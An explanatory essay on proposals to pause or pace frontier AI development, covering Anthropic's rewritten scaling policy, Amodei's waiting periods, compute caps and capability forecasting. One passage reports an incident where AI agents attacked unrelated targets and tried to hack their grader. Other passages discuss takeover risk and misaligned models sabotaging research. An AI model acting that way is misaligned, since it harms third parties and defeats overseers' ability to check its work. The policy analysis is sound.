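By 1 December, Lifland was saying that the group wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The United States would use the pause to gain time and show China that it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) whatever anyone else did. Even then, it would go as slowly as it could without losing its lead, while trying to slow China down.

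The pause has to cover research because stopping one training run achieves little. Lifland reported that, in the group's model, delaying a run by six weeks while research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought the model somewhat underestimated the delay. In August the group had suggested that the government could enforce a temporary halt by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.

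Dario Amodei, whose essay Lifland was answering, considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project's figures partly support this objection. It estimated that the United States was four to eight months ahead, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, since Chinese companies rely partly on American models and research. A pause by one country could therefore gain about a year, but Lifland wants many. Most of the benefit depends on the negotiations, and if they failed, the United States would have lost part of its lead. The time might not be entirely wasted, because American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by states, and a year spent on security could stop China from stealing the next advance.

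Whether China would respond to a pause depends on what each side thinks it would gain by racing. In Carlsmith's example, a country that races alone faces a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise shapes the world as it likes. If both countries hold back, the chance of extinction is 10%, and the outcome is somewhere between what each would want. If that outcome is valued halfway between a world led by oneself and one led by the rival, both holding back is better than racing alone for any country that values a rival-led world at more than about a ninth of its own. But if the rival is going to race anyway, racing is better on Carlsmith's numbers. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a visible pause could help by changing those expectations. It would do much less to persuade a government that did not believe in the danger.

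### Restarting, and the benefits lost

A halt that ends badly could leave the world worse off. If factories keep making chips during a pause and usable computing power doubles every year, developers who restart after three years can immediately train with eight times as much. Better algorithms discovered during the pause would add to the jump, and society would have less time to adapt than if the same progress had come gradually. The AI Futures Project compares unused computing power to dry tinder, and considers the problem worse for a long international agreement than for a short domestic pause. Governments could also shut down chip factories, but that would give a secret project with a large stock of chips a bigger advantage.

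Even a successful halt would delay the benefits of AI, including the new cures and abundant robotic labour mentioned in Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* How much is lost depends on which AI remains legal. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the group recommends, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 but continue to use capable AI. The economy still roughly doubles every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. MIRI's long moratorium would still allow specialised AI for problems such as medical research, but the world would give up much more of that growth.

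A rough calculation shows how much a halt must reduce the risk of extinction to be justified. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. On the very generous assumption that safe superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, a ten-year delay would be justified for someone who counts only the lives of people alive today if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 7.5 percentage points. On these terms, the delay isn't justified for anyone who puts the entire risk below that. The AI Futures Project, in an example from August, put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% with development at full speed. For someone who believes anything close to that, the loss from a ten-year delay is small by comparison. Counting future generations makes the required reduction much smaller, since they would never exist if humanity went extinct but would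 lose very little from a delay.

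## The case against binding promises to stop

Karnofsky believes that AI development may one day have to stop, but that no company should promise in advance to stop it. He came to that view at Anthropic, where he began working full-time on the Responsible Scaling Policy in January 2025. By February he was pushing for the rewrite that, a year later, dropped the pledge to pause. He accepted much of the responsibility for the change.

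Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) object for a different reason in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They think people's safety depends at least as much on how well institutions adapt to AI as on what developers do, so they would not make slowing AI the main defence.

### Promising without knowing what will help

People who want strict promises sometimes compare them to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. Ulysses knew which temptation was coming and roughly how long it would last, but Karnofsky thinks AI companies know much less about what they will face. A rigid promise makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it has predicted its future well, but if it has predicted badly, the promise makes it harder to do the right thing or forces it to spend a great deal on a small gain in safety.

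Karnofsky gave Anthropic's security work as an example. The old policy strongly emphasized preventing the theft of model weights, so staff concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Karnofsky thought those limits were a reasonable bet, but he worried that Anthropic had neglected many dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. He had encouraged the emphasis on weights himself, before he understood how hard it was to keep out the most capable attackers.

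The higher levels of the policy were a bigger problem, because their promise of better security was in practice a promise to stop for a long time. Most people understood these levels to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the use of models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

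KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argued that people worry too much about stopping AI by mistake. She called the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of regulating too little, and thought a society that stopped was unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. Her argument is good when a rule covers every developer, because a mistaken stop then usually causes only delay. But if a single company pauses by mistake, a less careful one may build the dangerous model first.

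### Reasons not to find the danger

A promise to pause gives a company a motive to conclude that it has not reached the threshold. Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop alone. That would have hurt the company badly and, Karnofsky thought, done little good for the public. He described enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards would be strong enough in time. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

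Suppose a pause would cost a company $20 billion, and its staff think there is a 40% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. An honest assessor could defend either answer. The company can avoid the pause without anyone lying, as long as the people involved lean slightly towards "no" in each doubtful judgement.

Karnofsky had a reason to make the old policy look unworkable, but his account also embarrasses his employer, which makes it easier to believe. His account is at least as good an argument against letting companies judge their own thresholds as against the promise itself. Dropping the promise removes only one motive for playing down a model's danger, because a company that sells the model would still rather not announce that it is dangerous.

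A demanding rule can also lead staff to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose, especially when it seems unreasonable to them. Karnofsky described confusion over "ASL-3 security", the security standard in the third of Anthropic's numbered sets of safeguards. Some people thought it meant that even skilled employees with authorised access to the model weights should be unable to steal them, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover sophisticated insiders, in which case Anthropic probably met the standard even without its new limits on outgoing data.

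### Stopping alone

Karnofsky also thought that a lone pause could make things worse. He expected some companies not far behind Anthropic to treat it as an opportunity, and to find it easier to recruit staff and raise money. He expected the public to be unimpressed, because Anthropic would probably be unable to show that the risk was either low or high, and stopping then might look like a false alarm. He thought the leader in a race was often in the best position to propose a draw.

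He did not rule out pausing alone, and had written a private document about the circumstances that might justify it. But he had little confidence that anyone could turn those circumstances into a rule, because they depended on the politics of the moment and on who would find the evidence convincing.

Whether a company reduces risk by pausing depends on how likely the pause is to persuade others to stop and how much more dangerous its competitors are. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build dangerous AI first, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful company does and 20% if the careless one does. The overall risk is 15%. If the careful company pauses alone and the careless one's chance of being first rises to 90%, the overall risk rises to 19%. If the pause persuades everyone to stop, suppose the risk falls to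 5%. Pausing then reduces the overall risk only if it has more than about a 29% chance of persuading the others. If the risk from the careless company were 12% instead of 20%, that threshold would fall to about 12%.

The pause also doesn't have to be open-ended. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposed that a company stop training more capable models, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume if nobody followed. In the first example, if the company resumed early enough that the careless company won only six times in ten, the pause would need just a 9% chance of persuading the others. But Irving shared some of Karnofsky's doubts about conditional promises, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do.

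Irving was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had criticised a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause but objects to campaigning mainly for unilateral ones. He wants to keep open a plan in which careful companies build powerful AI first, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that this plan is functionally the same as racing, since companies that race also think of themselves as the good guys. Mowshowitz put the burden of proof on anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone.

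The plan also needs a long enough lead. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) infers that Anthropic means to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause for safety research until its lead runs out. It expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, staying ahead gains very little time for safety work. But a short lead also makes Irving's pause riskier, because rivals could overtake the company before it resumed.

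### Goals a company can reach

Karnofsky still wanted companies to make public commitments, but to goals that are ambitious and achievable. He wrote that a runner gets a faster time by trying for a personal record than by trying for a world record. His best evidence was Anthropic's work to stop people from jailbreaking its models to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Because the policy had made this a declared company goal, teams with other priorities had to cooperate on it. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic's protections were stronger than they would have been without something like the policy, though he was unsure that the result justified the effort.

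The new policy therefore includes a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments. Karnofsky expected fear of embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews to motivate staff almost as well as the threat of a pause. Anthropic also promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that add significant risk. He expected these reports to be more honest than the old assessments because the company can now admit a high risk without having to stop. He conceded that another company could adopt the policy and publish a useless report, but hoped outsiders would compare the reports and shame the companies that wrote the worst ones.

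Outside review could do more, and Karnofsky wanted it to begin as soon as possible. He thought it would be hard to arrange because reviewers would see sensitive information and Anthropic could do little about an unfair verdict. Many potential reviewers also have friends at the company or might want donations from its staff. According to GovAI, Anthropic's policy requires an independent review only if a model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams and the company has also significantly redacted its report.

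### A promise that its author can rewrite

Habryka replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. He thought that a company that can change its conditions at any time has not committed to pausing, and that Anthropic should have presented the policy as an internal plan published for transparency. Another critic wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise, but said he had seen few specific examples of anyone relying on it.

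He also denied that Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it liked, arguing that the rewrite had taken a year of hard work. But Anthropic, which calls the policy a "voluntary framework" on its website, lists four further versions there by 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. Small corrections would not be a concern, but the company can clearly revise the text quickly when it wants to.

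Critics also pointed out that Anthropic's leaders, and Karnofsky himself, stand to make a lot of money if the company does well. This does not make their arguments wrong, but a flexible policy leaves more to their judgement. In a November passage quoted by Lifland, Amodei wrote that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders cannot check whether that condition has been met, because it depends on what the company's leaders believe.

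Another complaint was that Karnofsky treated the lack of political will as fixed, when the head of a leading AI company could help create that will by saying that a pause was possible and desirable. Anthropic's chief executive has since moved in that direction. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, though Amodei still opposes a pause.

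GovAI compared three courses open to Anthropic. The company could keep the pledge, pause when its safeguards were not ready and fall behind. It could keep the pledge until the last moment and then use its escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the existing risk. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why and publish more about its risks. GovAI's first reaction to the new policy was rather negative, but it came to prefer the third course because it concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment a company won't follow in practice.

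GovAI still worried that without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting to such risks will attract less attention than a pause would. Other companies may also copy the weaker commitments but not the reports. GovAI argued that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. It also thought Anthropic could easily have made more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for safety work or a board vote before releasing very capable models, and noted that Anthropic still mostly evaluates itself.

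The temptation GovAI saw in the escape clause remains. Under the new policy, Anthropic can still justify a release partly by arguing that its model adds little to the risk from other developers' models, although its board and a separate trust must approve the report. GovAI's preference also depends on its belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. Someone who thought there was a fair chance Anthropic would keep the pledge would consider its loss more serious.

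### Preparing society instead

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that when it transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. Even if AI designs drugs faster, for example, clinical trials will still take years unless someone finds a way to speed up testing. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics overlook such bottlenecks, and that these critics concentrate on slowing the technology. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm.

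Narayanan and Kapoor first set out this outlook in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. An obvious objection is that some harms will come before institutions have adapted. A hospital may need years to adopt AI safely, while a criminal can use it to attack the hospital immediately. In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* (2026), Gabe and Shimi argue that destructive uses of a new technology are generally easier to find than constructive ones, and that society can no longer reliably absorb such shocks.

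Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. But they argue that keeping dangerous abilities out of circulation would gain a few months at most. Nuclear controls partly worked because weapons need enriched uranium, and that requirement is hard to get around. The techniques for building AI, however, are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Enforcing a lasting restriction would require increasingly intrusive powers over what companies and researchers may publish.

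Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into defences that work whichever model an attacker uses. Against cyberattacks, they favour AI-assisted security testing for hospitals and small businesses as well as technology companies, and payments to people who report flaws. Against biological attacks, they favour screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. They note that software tools have been "superhuman" at finding security flaws for years. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Defenders had a harder time in the internet's early years, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that government action could plausibly have reduced the damage.

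A delay and better defences can also work together. Suppose hospitals need 18 months to protect themselves against a new kind of attack, and freely available models can carry it out six months after the first leading model can. If the developer withholds its model and the hospitals start work when that model gains the ability, they are exposed for a year. If they start a year earlier, they are ready just in time, but only because the developer withheld the model for those six months.

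The hospitals have to start preparing before the danger is obvious, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not known for doing this well. The slow institutions that they expect to delay AI's effects may also delay the defences. Caution does not always slow adoption where mistakes would do serious harm, either. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warned in *Load-Bearing* that AI was rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States and that adoption was outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. This strengthens the case for resilience but gives less reason to expect that there will be time to build it.

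AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive adopters, not the most careful, determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having to buy or approve anything. AI companies face even fewer obstacles when they use their own models for research. If those models can automate AI research, a dangerous jump in capability could happen inside a company before outside institutions had anything to respond to.

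Kapoor and colleagues have tested for that possibility. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended work. Tasks with easily checked answers include mathematical proofs, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI helped to produce in November 2026. To test open-ended work, they had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which could produce different results.

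Their view also depends on society being able to survive AI's harms and learn from them. Better software and DNA screening would help against criminals and terrorists, but much less against an AI system that could permanently take control from people. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discussed. The AI Futures Project compares this attitude to that of some people in early March 2020, who considered a COVID pandemic too speculative to worry about because the virus had not yet spread widely outside China. It argues that being unsure whether a danger is real doesn't justify acting as if it isn't.

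## The case for limiting the speed of AI development

Slower AI progress would give hospitals longer to repair their defences and researchers longer to make models safe, even if nobody knows where the danger begins. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares this to "flattening the curve". He is concerned more about AI generally outpacing the response to it than about any single risk. Congress can take longer to pass a law than a company takes to build its next model, and cyberdefenders may still be recovering from one model when anyone can download an equally capable one.

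Pacing would also make thresholds easier to use, because the safety margin they need grows exponentially with the speed of progress. If tests ran every three months and pacing lengthened the doubling time of capability from 3.6 to 7.2 months, the margin would fall from a factor of about 180 to about 13 for a safeguard that takes two years, and from 10 to about 3 for one that takes nine months.

### The July letter

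"Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, also signed.

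The letter's signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks". Each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the technical or political tools to slow them all down together. The signatories wanted the US government to help develop such tools, particularly for AI development that AI carries out. They did not say what speed would be safe or how anyone would enforce it. That made the letter easy to sign, so it is better evidence that people inside the companies were worried than that they agreed on a remedy.

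### Why Amodei changed his mind

Six weeks later, Amodei called for the slowdown itself, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because developers were increasingly using it to help build its successors. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

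The second was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Amodei described a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was minimal, but he thought a more capable swarm with similar motives could have been catastrophic. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Similar but less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic and other companies.

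OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed "for much longer". The incident is good evidence that current models will sometimes do serious harm that nobody asked for. It is much weaker evidence of when they will be able to do so on a catastrophic scale, and Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is a judgement.

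Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense", because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He wrote that studying alignment in them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do show these behaviors, so he believes that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

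A year is more useful to alignment researchers now than it was in 2023 because they can learn more from current models. But they will probably learn even more from next year's models, so this argument alone does not show when to slow down. It also leaves out work that never needed advanced models, such as securing data centres or writing laws.

Amodei proposed to slow AI in three steps, which could overlap:

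1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that others can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent them from cooperating.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

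### Input limits, safety gates and speed limits

Leicht complained in November that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice. He expected politicians to attempt it soon anyway, and to shut down one or two labs or ban self-improvement if nobody had prepared anything better. Supporters of rapid progress therefore also have a reason to want a workable method, which might spare them a harsher crackdown.

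Leicht distinguishes three ways to slow AI development. An input limit reduces the resources, especially computing power, that companies put into improving AI. Input limits are easy to measure and agree on, but he thinks companies could get around them fairly easily. A safety gate requires a company to meet a safety standard before it continues, which brings back the problem of judging whether a model is dangerous. A speed limit allows only so much progress in a given period, and a government would need a reliable measure of progress to enforce it. Leicht would combine all three in sequence, because he thinks these problems make each one almost unworkable alone today.

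The law that Amodei proposed later that month uses more than one of these methods. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he set out five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
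3. Embedded evaluators check the companies' safety practices from inside.
4. Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security.

Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei would mostly let states pass stricter laws, and he does not want companies to escape liability for harm just because they complied with the federal law.

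The fourth principle was the newest. Lifland quotes Amodei suggesting a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a government agency could lengthen substantially. He wants to prevent what he calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. He calls the wait a speed limit, but it works by restricting an input, the newest model's labour.

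The wait could also give people some time to find out whether a new model is secretly misaligned before it can influence its successor. AI Futures Project made this argument in August for a stricter version, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. That would delay when AI could sabotage the research or align the next model to itself.

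Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, during which its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. It has also delayed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 others following.

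### Capping the computing power for research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed an input limit on behalf of the AI Futures Project. Companies would first disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The companies would then move most of that computing power away from work that makes AI more capable.

To account for how it uses its chips, a company first logs every job, including who ran it, for how long and on which model. It then uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs by whether they contribute to capabilities, and converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. Finally, it publishes the share of chip time that went to each use and the share that sat idle.

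Work counts towards capabilities if it improves them at all, even if it also makes models safer. This includes experiments with algorithms and data, training stronger models, and running existing models to help with either. If a company trains on its customers' conversations, the computing power that produced them also counts, so the company can't label the production of training data as customer service.

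In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts with 64% of its computing power on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. After the change, capabilities research falls to 19% and serving customers rises to 51%, which gives the company far more capacity to sell. It also devotes nearly three times as much as before to other research, including safety. Leicht noted that Mark Zuckerberg had suggested a similar shift at Meta, and that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who is sceptical of recursive self-improvement, had also favoured spending more on products.

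Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very fast progress driven by AI improving AI) by a year. They assume that the cap takes effect almost immediately and that companies cannot hide much capabilities work elsewhere. The estimate also depends on how much research slows with less computing power.

Such an estimate is sensitive to the assumed relationship between computing power and the speed of progress. Suppose a company cuts the share of its computing power spent on capabilities from 64% to 15%, and its total stays the same. If the speed of progress rises with the square root of the computing power spent on it, progress slows by about half, and a year's work takes about a year longer. If speed is directly proportional to computing power, the delay is more than three years. If it rises only with the fourth root, because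 good ideas matter much more than experiments, the delay is about five months. These are not Larsen and Dean's equations, but any estimate needs some such assumption, and nobody has run a large company this way to find out which is right.

The cap also limits computing power only as a share of a company's total, so the amount allowed grows with the total. If a company doubled its total computing power every year, 15% of the new total would exceed the original 64% after a little over two years. A government would have to keep lowering the cap to hold the pace steady. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to set up a more lasting system.

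Larsen and Dean argue that nearly every other kind of pacing needs the same disclosures. For example, a company that promised to use only old models for research could break that promise using computing power it had not reported. The disclosures would also let competitors see that a company claiming to slow down really was. But the proposal is new, and Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

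### How much time a waiting period would gain

When a company has to wait before using its newest model, its research continues with the previous one. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research, so that four models take eight, four, two and one months to build, or 15 months in all. If the company has to wait two months before using each new model, they take eight, five, three and two months, or 18 in all. Each wait adds one month, because research continues during the wait at half the speed the new model would allow.

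Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Amodei's plan. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay before superintelligence. The table gives Lifland's medians for the two earlier milestones and Gould and Bostock's results for superintelligence.

| Wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
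|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days (60 for superintelligence) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

These results roughly agree, but they come from the same model, so they do not confirm each other. Lifland stresses that his are highly uncertain. He also assumed, generously, that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Even so, the delay falls well short of the one or two years Amodei hopes for. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require each new model to sit unused for nearly six months. The required wait is probably longer, because the 60-day wait produces less delay per day than the 14-day one.

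Anthropic's other delay gains even less time on these estimates. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may be substantial for Anthropic's position in the race, but on Lifland's estimate the delay gives society only two or three days.

Amodei could answer that a short wait is a trial, and that he wants an agency to be able to extend it. Lifland agrees that even 14 days is good practice, and supports the longer wait as a first step. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is less patient, comparing the situation to driving through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, where the sensible thing is to stop the car. On his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude remain once recursive self-improvement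 takes off, the 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

### Whether pacing avoids thresholds

Much of Amodei's plan still depends on thresholds. His fifth principle requires them, and his fourth applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could release a series of models, each slightly better than the last, and argue that none of them had to wait. Regulators could close this loophole by comparing each model with the newest one that had completed its wait, but they would still have to decide how large an improvement counts as significant. Anthropic's own 14-day rule covers any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and the company itself decides which models meet that description.

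"Full" recursive self-improvement is no easier to define. An engineer who approves each of an AI system's experiments after glancing at a summary is intervening, but may not understand much of the work. Constantin reported that Anthropic has already said it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Meeting that threshold evidently did not settle how much the company should slow down.

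The nine-month rule doesn't require measuring capability, because an auditor needs only the date a model finished training. Companies could still try to improve an old model with further training, so the rule would have to define when an old model becomes a new one. A compute cap doesn't require measuring capability either, but someone has to decide which research counts. Larsen and Dean admit that this is hard to define and that many cases are borderline.

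To get around part of that problem, AI Futures Project proposed in August that companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors would not have to judge whether each project was really about safety, because a company would be reluctant to give its rivals its best ideas for making AI more capable. The government would adjust the minimums as it measured how quickly AI was improving.

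Mistakes also matter less when a rule limits speed than when it requires stopping at a danger threshold. If a company misclassifies some of its work and spends 20% on capabilities under a 15% cap, its research goes about 15% faster than the cap allows, on the square-root assumption above. If it misjudges a danger threshold, it may deploy a model that is too dangerous to release. A speed limit can therefore work with definitions that would be too vague for a promise to stop.

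But someone must still choose when to begin slowing down, how much, and whether to stop completely. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as controlling when AI above "a specified capability level" arrives. The last of its August options was a limit on risk, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A 1% monthly risk adds up to more than 11% over a year, so the choice of limit would matter a great deal. Independent assessors would have to estimate the risk without any record of similar disasters.

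Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to relying on safety cases at present. A safety case is a company's argument that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. Westover thinks nobody yet knows how to make a convincing one for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Even an accurate assessment might come too late, because stopping at the last moment may be harder than expected. Limiting computing power now would leave more room to stop, but this would help only if someone eventually did stop.

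### Who gains from a slower race

Critics often suspect that the leading companies want rules to keep competitors out. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself. Established companies can afford auditors, risk assessments and lawyers more easily than a new one can. Limiting the law to companies at the frontier partly answers this objection, because a small start-up would be exempt, but a challenger would still face these costs just as it began to catch up.

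A compute cap could also preserve the existing order. If two companies each spent 15% of their computing power on research, one with ten times as many chips as the other could still put ten times as much computing power into it. Westover fears a different kind of capture, in which auditors approve unconvincing safety cases and companies carry on dangerously with official approval. This is a reason for simple rules that leave auditors little discretion.

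Others doubt that Anthropic means what it says. When the company suggested a global slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine, and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's "race to the top", its attempt to lead the industry and set a good example, draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

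Some of Anthropic's recent choices do put it at a disadvantage. A waiting period most hurts the company whose new models help its researchers most, and METR's finding suggests that the harm to Anthropic would be large. If every company had to wait, though, Anthropic would also be safer from a rival whose research suddenly sped up because of a new model. The Straits Times attributed the gap between the 14 days Anthropic accepted and the 60 to 90 it recommended for everyone to investor pressure. A self-interested leading company would choose a short wait for itself, but a sincere one might do the same if it expected to lose its lead by waiting longer alone.

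## Can dangerous capabilities be predicted in advance?

A company that needs two years to protect its models from state-backed hackers has to know two years ahead that it will need the protection. Developers can quite accurately forecast a model's training loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next piece of text. Their forecasts of its score on a particular test, such as fixing bugs in real software, are less accurate. Predicting when it will be able to cause serious harm is harder still, and hardly anyone has been able to check such a prediction.

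Predictions become less accurate as they move from loss to test scores to real-world harm, because more factors affect the outcome. Loss is an average over a vast number of guesses, so chance mostly cancels out. A test may have only a few dozen or a few hundred tasks, so chance affects the score more, and the score also depends on later training and on the tools that testers give the model. Whether a model causes harm depends on all of these factors, as well as on who uses it, how often they try and what defences they face.

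### Why training loss is predictable

Loss falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law, as models and their training data grow. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues published the version now known as the Chinchilla law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the amount of text it trains on. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Researchers estimate E, A, B and the two exponents from training runs they can afford. If α were 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in parameters would halve the part of the loss that comes from the model being too small. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) note that earlier researchers found that such laws hold over many orders of magnitude.

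A developer can therefore estimate the loss of a very large model before paying to train it. But nobody can tell from the loss whether the model can guide an amateur through growing a virus. The formula also leaves out training by trial and error after the initial run, and the computing power a model uses to reason before it answers. Both have become much more important since 2024.

### How a smooth gain can look sudden

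Suppose a task takes n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the model completes the task with probability p^n.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Almost 0% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

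On the 50-step task, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% turns a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. A tester who counted only completed tasks would have very little warning of this change. At 90% per step, the model completes the task about once in 194 attempts, so the tester would have about a 60% chance of seeing no successes in 100 attempts.

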